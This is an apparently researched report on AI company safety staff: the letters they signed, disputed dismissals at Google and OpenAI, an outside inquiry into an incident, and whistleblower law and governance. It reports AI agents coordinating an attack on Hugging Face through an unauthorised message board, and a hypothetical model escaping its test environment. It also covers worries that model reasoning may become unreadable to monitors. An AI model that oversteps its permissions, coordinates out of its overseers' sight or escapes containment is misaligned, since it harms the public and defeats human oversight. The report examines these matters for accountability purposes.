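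Coxon's effect is also hard to identify. In the week of his post, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its development alongside other companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But Altman had already said much the same in July, and OpenAI had paused some training in August. Coxon probably widened the audience more than he changed the leaders' stated opinions. The post's more than 150 million views were also exceptional. Several other safety staff had left major AI companies in the preceding months, and few people outside the industry could name them.

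### Two open letters

Eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn" in June 2024. Most of its demands concerned the treatment of people who might raise concerns, although *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered it as a warning about advanced AI. The signers asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture that tolerates open criticism. The last demand, and the hardest for an employer to accept, was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

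The signers did not trust companies to supervise themselves. They wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, were not enough, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

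The open letter's wording made it easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself. They used "pacing" instead of "pause", a word that had long been bitterly argued over, and did not spell out the risk of extinction. People who thought a slowdown was years away could therefore sign alongside people who wanted one immediately. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Leo Gao, a researcher at the same company, warned that the world was racing towards a point where AI's ability to build better AI would take off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

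Signing the statement also did not require accusing an employer or manager of anything. The statement blamed competitive pressure affecting every company and country, and addressed its request to a government. The 2024 signers, by contrast, had asked their employers to give up legal powers over them.

By one count reproduced by thezvi, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's combined. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people in sales and support, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic, and staff there could see that their chief executive had signed, so the lower share at Google doesn't show that its researchers worried less.

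Whether signing counts as dissent depends on the signer's employer. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that pacing might be needed and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the company. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Google offered only a general statement about safety and that Meta declined to comment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since been among those who want to keep going at full speed, which puts him at odds with the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who signed.

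Leaders' signatures made the request more credible to governments and safer for junior staff to support. But leaders could sign without giving anything up, because a slowdown would begin only if others agreed. Within weeks OpenAI paused some training on its own, so one company could slow down despite competitive pressure. A request that each company delay a named model for a fixed time would be a better test of dissent. Far fewer executives would sign it, but the signatures it did get would be more informative.

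Public warnings of this kind can also help lawyers argue in court that a company knew about a danger, even if the warnings revealed no secret. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, quotes current and former employees on the danger of an irreversible loss of control.

### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

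The earliest of the disputed dismissals, Timnit Gebru's, concerned a paper she co-wrote in 2020 while leading Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The paper described the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and tendency to reproduce bias. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in an e-mail to an internal group.

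Google told Gebru in December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that her e-mail was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive apologised for the distrust her departure had caused. The paper appeared the following March with Gebru's name on it. By then Google had dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. It had also promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures.

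OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, later said that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign states were far too weak, and that he had angered managers by sharing it with some board members. He said the alleged leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns.

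In both cases the company could cite a rule, and the employee had recently embarrassed a manager. This does not prove that the rule was a pretext, because people who argue hard for safety are also more likely to consult outsiders and so come close to breaking confidentiality rules.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The most recent dismissals came after OpenAI took the unusual step of letting outside researchers examine what its AI agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They tried to work out independently how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,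 reasoning and collaboration*).

They published their report on 26 August and stated that, beyond the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Coxon later said the findings had been a turning point for him. The investigators called their inquiry brief, and six days is a short time to understand the behaviour of hundreds of agents.

OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, says that Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for the inquiry, which meant he had to win the investigators' trust while protecting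 his employer's secrets from them. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni were also trying to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and staff can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. A different design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build such models. Balesni says that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

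On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff interviewed several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing". The security staff asked these three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

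About a week later, around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. The company said publicly that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers say it gave them nothing in writing and told each of them something different.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still being written |
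| Mikita Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets, and he kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | She had asked for her access to end, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny having leaked confidential information outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies published on 8 October, they say the article in The Information damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the article's source. The three asked for little for themselves, but wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, avoid developments that made models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

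OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed about monitoring and outside assessors. It also told KJZZ that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

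### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not approved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail account itself. The researchers mention a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

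Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, considers the reported reasons weak and probably a pretext, partly because they differed so much for three people dismissed at the same time. The timing also fits the researchers' explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking, and that he believed OpenAI had fired him for it.

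Some evidence also supports the company's account. It had tolerated loud criticism from these employees, and Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what it did and glad to be allowed to say so. Companies closely guard the internal design of their models. Anthropic also excluded model designs when it agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like its employees'. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, as thezvi concedes. The disappearing messages don't settle whether there was a leak, because they left neither the company nor the researchers with proof.

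Three kinds of evidence would help test the researchers' account. OpenAI could publish its rules on outside contacts as they stood in August, which it calls clear but the researchers say staff were still working out. It could also let an independent reviewer read the investigation file, with the researchers' consent. The reviewer could then compare the three researchers with other employees whom the security team questioned. If people who had used Signal in the same way but had never objected to anything kept their jobs, the researchers' account would become much more likely. American nuclear law uses a similar test, requiring an employer to show that it would have punished the worker even if the worker had not raised concerns.

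As soon as the first report appeared, a week before the researchers published their side, Representative Greg Casar said that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. The letter does not oblige OpenAI to answer fully. The Democrats complained that the company's reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings that two employees gave executives before the Hugging Face attack.

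The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, whereas METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, according to thezvi. All three researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Balesni said that in the week he left, auditors were already haggling with the company over small improvements in access.

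Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm it. The claim is still plausible, because even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, employees who don't know them can't tell which of their own conversations might get them fired.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio won a Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. In an essay in the newsletter Transformer (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would be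 worse. He also says he used to believe whatever let him carry on with research he loved, and suspects that others are doing the same.

Bengio admits that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them. Those who stay have a financial interest. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires.

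Wiblin makes the case for arguing from inside. He thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for little effort, because many employees want to do the right thing and managers fear losing them. For example, he asked Anthropic's staff to object to a draft federal law that the company was promoting, under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to stop a dangerous training run. He also thinks staff should sometimes quit and speak out. Objecting from inside and quitting depend on each other, as Hirschman argued of voice and exit.

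Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August and joined METR, where he can still examine AI companies without working for one. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. A few weeks after Benton left, David Robinson left OpenAI because he thought its method of trial and error had become too dangerous. He made his case in The Atlantic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

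Much of the dispute over whether to stay or resign depends on what a replacement would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher wins four safety improvements a year and a replacement would win three. Staying for two more years then adds two improvements, because the replacement would have won six of the eight. Suppose also that one public resignation in 50 leads to a change worth 50 ordinary improvements, while the rest achieve nothing. Resigning is then worth one improvement on average, so the researcher should stay. If the replacement would do just as well, staying adds nothing and the researcher should resign.

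This calculation leaves out what the researcher would achieve in another job, and any harm done by helping the company to build its models. Both matter a great deal to Bengio, and they make the answer different for different people. Someone who trains more powerful models, as Coxon did, contributes directly to the race, while someone who tests them for dangerous abilities may slow it down. An employee who is hard to replace has more influence by staying, but would also do more damage to the company's plans by leaving.

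Testing Hirschman's theory by checking whether objections become rarer or fail more often after people leave would also help to settle this dispute. Departures for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's job, would be the most useful to study, because a protest resignation often follows a conflict that has already weakened the team. If nothing changed after these unrelated departures, Bengio's critics would have to explain what the people who left had been achieving.

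To assess the effect of resignations, someone would need to follow the people who quit, including the many whose farewell posts drew little attention, and check whether their old employers changed anything or found it harder to hire. Their new employers matter too. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR will look better if METR finds problems that Anthropic's staff missed or could not get managers to fix.

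## What laws and company policies offer staff who raise concerns

No general American law protects private-sector employees who report a danger. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of specific laws, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection to the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

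An invented case helps to compare the rules. Maya tests models for dangerous abilities at a large AI company in San Francisco. In 4 of 200 runs, a new model escapes its test environment and reaches the open internet. Her manager blames a fault in the test software, leaves the four runs out of the safety report and lets the release go ahead. Maya thinks this is a serious mistake, but she isn't certain, and no statute plainly forbids selling a model that sometimes escapes from a test.

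California has long protected employees who tell a government agency, or a manager who can investigate, about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. Until 2026, Maya would have had to find a law that her company had broken. If the company was publicly traded, she could have turned to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act would have helped if the company had told investors that the model never escaped, but probably not if it had told them nothing.

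### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act's special protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Maya qualifies because testing is her job. A product engineer who notices the same four runs probably doesn't, and would have to rely on the older California law.

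A contractor doing Maya's job would not qualify either. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's late amendments. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who was eligible. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) was also critical, but credited the law with requiring an internal reporting channel and notices telling staff their rights.

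Maya can report a large enough danger even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the things the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An escape fits the list, but Maya would still have to explain how a later escape could do that much harm.

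Many serious complaints fall below this threshold. A product can harm many children one at a time without creating a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

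Maya can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, however small the danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Maya's manager has probably breached the company's framework if it requires staff to investigate every escape, but Maya has much less to report if it only commits the company to reviewing unusual results "as appropriate".

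SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect a leak to a journalist or a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. A memo to a single board member may or may not be protected, because it is arguable whether one director has authority over an employee.

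Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give those who do monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. This gives directors information that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, but it may arrive late. If an employee reports a concern about an upcoming release the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not see it for three months, and the law does not delay the release in the meantime.

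An employee protected by California's SB 53 can sue if the company punishes her for raising concerns. The burden of proof is the same as under American nuclear law and falls mostly on the employer. She can also ask for a quick court order to stop the retaliation. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence, and any order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, she can recover legal fees and use remedies under other California laws, but SB 53 offers no reward for reporting.

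### Enforcement so far

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the law's safety and publication rules. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

There are no official figures yet on how many people have used the new protections. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is due on 1 January 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law. No publicly reported court ruling has settled who counts as a covered employee.

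The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project could only argue about the wording, but an employee might have known how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release.

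*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. A state agency that receives only a company's own summaries will struggle to find a test result the company left out, but Maya could tell it where to look.

### New York and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and adds no whistleblower protection. Maya would still be better off in New York in one respect, because the state's general labour law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or threaten 50 people. The labour law also covers individual contractors. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. Connecticut's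 approach to frontier AI is narrower than California's and concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam, in *United States*.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. If an employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had other grounds.

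The directive still depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act creates duties that an employer could breach. In Europe, a company that offers one of the most capable models must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, so ignoring Maya's four runs might itself be illegal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises frontier AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can anonymously send the office documents and then answer questions through a secure inbox. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool, but if her employer identified and dismissed her, she probably couldn't rely on a European country's employment law to get her job back.

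### The proposed federal law

US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill fits Maya's complaint better than any law now in force in California. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Maya would not have to show that the model might cause a billion dollars of damage, or that her manager had broken another law.

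Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee could report her concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice her lost pay. If she earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, she would receive $600,000, though a researcher with valuable unvested shares could lose far more than that. The bill would also stop companies from using an employment contract to force these disputes into private arbitration. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office emphasises that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from talking to the government at all.

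The bill has not passed. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues present the inclusion of contractors as an improvement in the amendment, but Legal 500 describes the original bill as covering them too. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers.

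| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Protects reports of legal dangers? | Covers contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only catastrophic ones | No |
| New York's labour law | In force | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, individuals |
| EU directive | In force for the AI Act | Generally no | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes in the defence-bill version |

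Other federal bills could weaken Maya's protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace the state frontier laws with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress removed a company's duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework, Maya could no longer report a breach of that duty. Whether she was worse off overall would depend on how strict the new federal duties were and whether the new protections covered reports about them.

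### What companies promise

SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer covered staff an anonymous channel and to keep directors informed. Company policies matter most where they go beyond these requirements or apply to employees the law doesn't cover.

| Company | Anonymous reporting | Investigation and access to the board | Criticism by former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To the Responsible Scaling Officer | Complaints about the officer go to directors | Promises not to use contracts to stop people raising safety concerns |
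| OpenAI | Hotline for employees and contractors | The company investigates; the board set up the hotline | Released most former staff from non-disparagement promises in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's helpline | Google's compliance staff | Not spelled out publicly |
| Meta | Company-wide channel | A board committee oversees complaints about accounting | Has enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
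| Microsoft | Company-wide channel, which also takes concerns about its AI framework | Microsoft's compliance staff | Allows former staff to discuss conduct they consider illegal, such as harassment |
| xAI | Not spelled out publicly | Not spelled out publicly | Not spelled out publicly |

Anthropic's written policy is the most specific to AI safety. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees compliance with the company's safety policy, so a complaint that the safety policy isn't working may go to the person in charge of it. Taking the complaint to directors instead helps only if the person complaining recognises that the officer is part of the problem. xAI has promised to protect employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but Maya's four runs might not seem like an imminent threat to anyone.

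Meta's 2017 severance agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, became public in 2025, when an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company. Her book wasn't about frontier AI, but the order shows that a non-disparagement clause can still restrict someone eight years later. Microsoft's promise to former staff, like ordinary whistleblower law, covers only conduct they believe to be illegal.

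None of the six companies is known to let staff take a concern to an outside evaluator without permission. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research discourages this because it requires Apollo to report unapproved contacts to the company. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 asked for clearer rules on such contacts, but the company has not published any.

### Rating the safety frameworks

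Because SB 53 lets employees report a breach of their company's own framework, their rights depend partly on how the framework is worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave twelve companies' frameworks a percentage score on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score, they published the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They weighted some criteria more heavily than others and grouped the criteria into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

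Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. That is higher than any single company's score because different companies lead on different criteria. It is also three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying practices that a rival has already adopted.

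The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practices would have scored 75%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not make clear who had the final say.

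These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that written commitments may not reflect practice. Three of them helped write the standard they used, which strict readers might count against the scores. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August.

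The ratings and the law give companies conflicting incentives. A precise promise earns a better score than a vague one, but it carries more legal risk, because under SB 53 the company faces penalties if it breaks the promise, and staff have something definite to report. Regulators could reduce this conflict by setting a minimum level of detail for these promises.

### The case for confidentiality

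Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A report that a model can help make a weapon may reveal which steps it helps with. A description of how a model escaped could help an attacker repeat the escape, at least until staff fix the fault. California's legislature kept whistleblower reports out of public records for this reason, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

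To protect trade secrets, companies also restrict what staff can say. Rivals could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and foreign governments want the same information. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that let researchers discuss model designs freely with outsiders might find it harder to sue a competitor that stole them. Managers also need people to speak openly in meetings. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the researchers it dismissed in October had broken "the trust essential to our work".

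Confidentiality can hide mistakes. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies' ownership of their algorithms shields them from scrutiny, and proposed whistleblower protection as one way to counter this. Katyal was mainly concerned with discrimination, but Maya has the same problem because her employer owns the evidence that would support her complaint. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, makes the related point that AI companies, for now, decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

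Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, anyone may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee could therefore show her test records to a lawyer and ask whether the company had broken California's SB 53. The act wouldn't protect her if she believed that a model's release was dangerous but legal.

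### Routes to approved outsiders

Several proposals would let staff consult experts outside the company without publishing its secrets. The simplest, which needs no new law, is Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. It helps insiders write a question without confidential details and passes it to independent experts. Maya could ask whether 4 escapes in 200 runs are likely to come from faulty test software. The answer might reassure her or strengthen her case, but the experts couldn't check the records.

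Governments could also choose which outsiders staff can take concerns to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which led to SB 53, recommended both whistleblower protection and legal "safe harbours" for outside evaluators. Protecting an employee's right to speak to an evaluator does little good if the evaluator could be sued for acting on the information. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), California created a system that month for certifying independent evaluators. Legislators could add certified evaluators to the people SB 53 allows staff to tell about their concerns.

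Anthropic's draft bill includes part of such a route. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check Maya's account without her taking any documents out of the building. The 72-hour duty might not apply to her case, though, because a model that escaped in 2% of its tests could be dangerous without posing an imminent risk.

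The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to independent audits and an independent committee to review the findings. Two weeks later, Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's dismissals showed the danger of relying on self-policing. An auditor whom the company can replace is less free to listen to the company's staff than one who answers to a regulator.

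Any such route has to limit how many people learn the secrets. If 20 outsiders each had an independent 1% chance of leaking something each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18%, compared with about 5% for five outsiders. A short list of evaluators with secure computers and a legal duty of confidentiality would therefore address much of the companies' objection. It would also make each evaluator's independence more important, because Maya would have fewer people to turn to if the first one dismissed her concern.

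## How far lessons from aviation and nuclear power apply to AI companies

Employees usually blow the whistle only after a company's ordinary checks have failed. Aviation, nuclear power and the US Navy's submarine programme have spent decades building checks that don't require anyone to risk their career. In 2026 AI companies began to copy some of them by writing safety cases, making training runs easier to stop and letting outside inspectors into their offices. They have done less to separate the staff who assess risks from those who decide whether to take them.

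### Lines of responsibility and internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt a structure common in banking. The researchers and product managers who build a model are responsible for its risks. Specialists in safety, risk and compliance advise them, set standards and challenge their judgements. Internal auditors, who manage no risks themselves, check whether everyone else is doing what they claim, and report directly to the board.

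Schuett argued in a second article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, that auditors could find safety practices that don't work and receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors could also give directors information that hadn't passed through the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no such source in 2023, when they relied on screenshots that executives had supplied.

Many banks had this structure before the financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had given them a misplaced sense of security. Risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

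OpenAI has parts of this structure. The Preparedness Framework describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, so some members may be judging risks their own departments have taken. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the group's leadership rotated yearly, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. With yearly rotation, a leader who blocks a popular project may also soon be working for the people who wanted it.

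OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires staff to record why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. The company also reviews whether its risk managers follow the framework. But the framework doesn't mention internal auditors who answer to the board, even though OpenAI uses outside audits for information security. Stelling and colleagues' ratings of safety frameworks showed that this omission is not unusual.

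The company's documents give the decision to different people at different stages.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who advises or raises the alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go ahead with a frontier training run | Staff, who can record dissents | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Whether to release a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, unless the board or its safety committee intervenes |
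| Whether to stop work after a top-priority alert | Monitoring system | Safety, security and research teams |
| Whether to change the governance framework | Advisory group, heads of safety and security, lawyers, executives | Managers, in a process run by the legal department; two boards oversee major changes |

An internal auditor could count how often leaders reject the advisory group's recommendations and how often recorded dissents change a decision. Without such figures, directors can't easily tell an influential advisory group from one that recommends whatever managers already want.

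### Safety cases

The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation and have a regulator accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits each safety case to a given context, so a case for a chatbot would not cover the same model with access to a company's servers.

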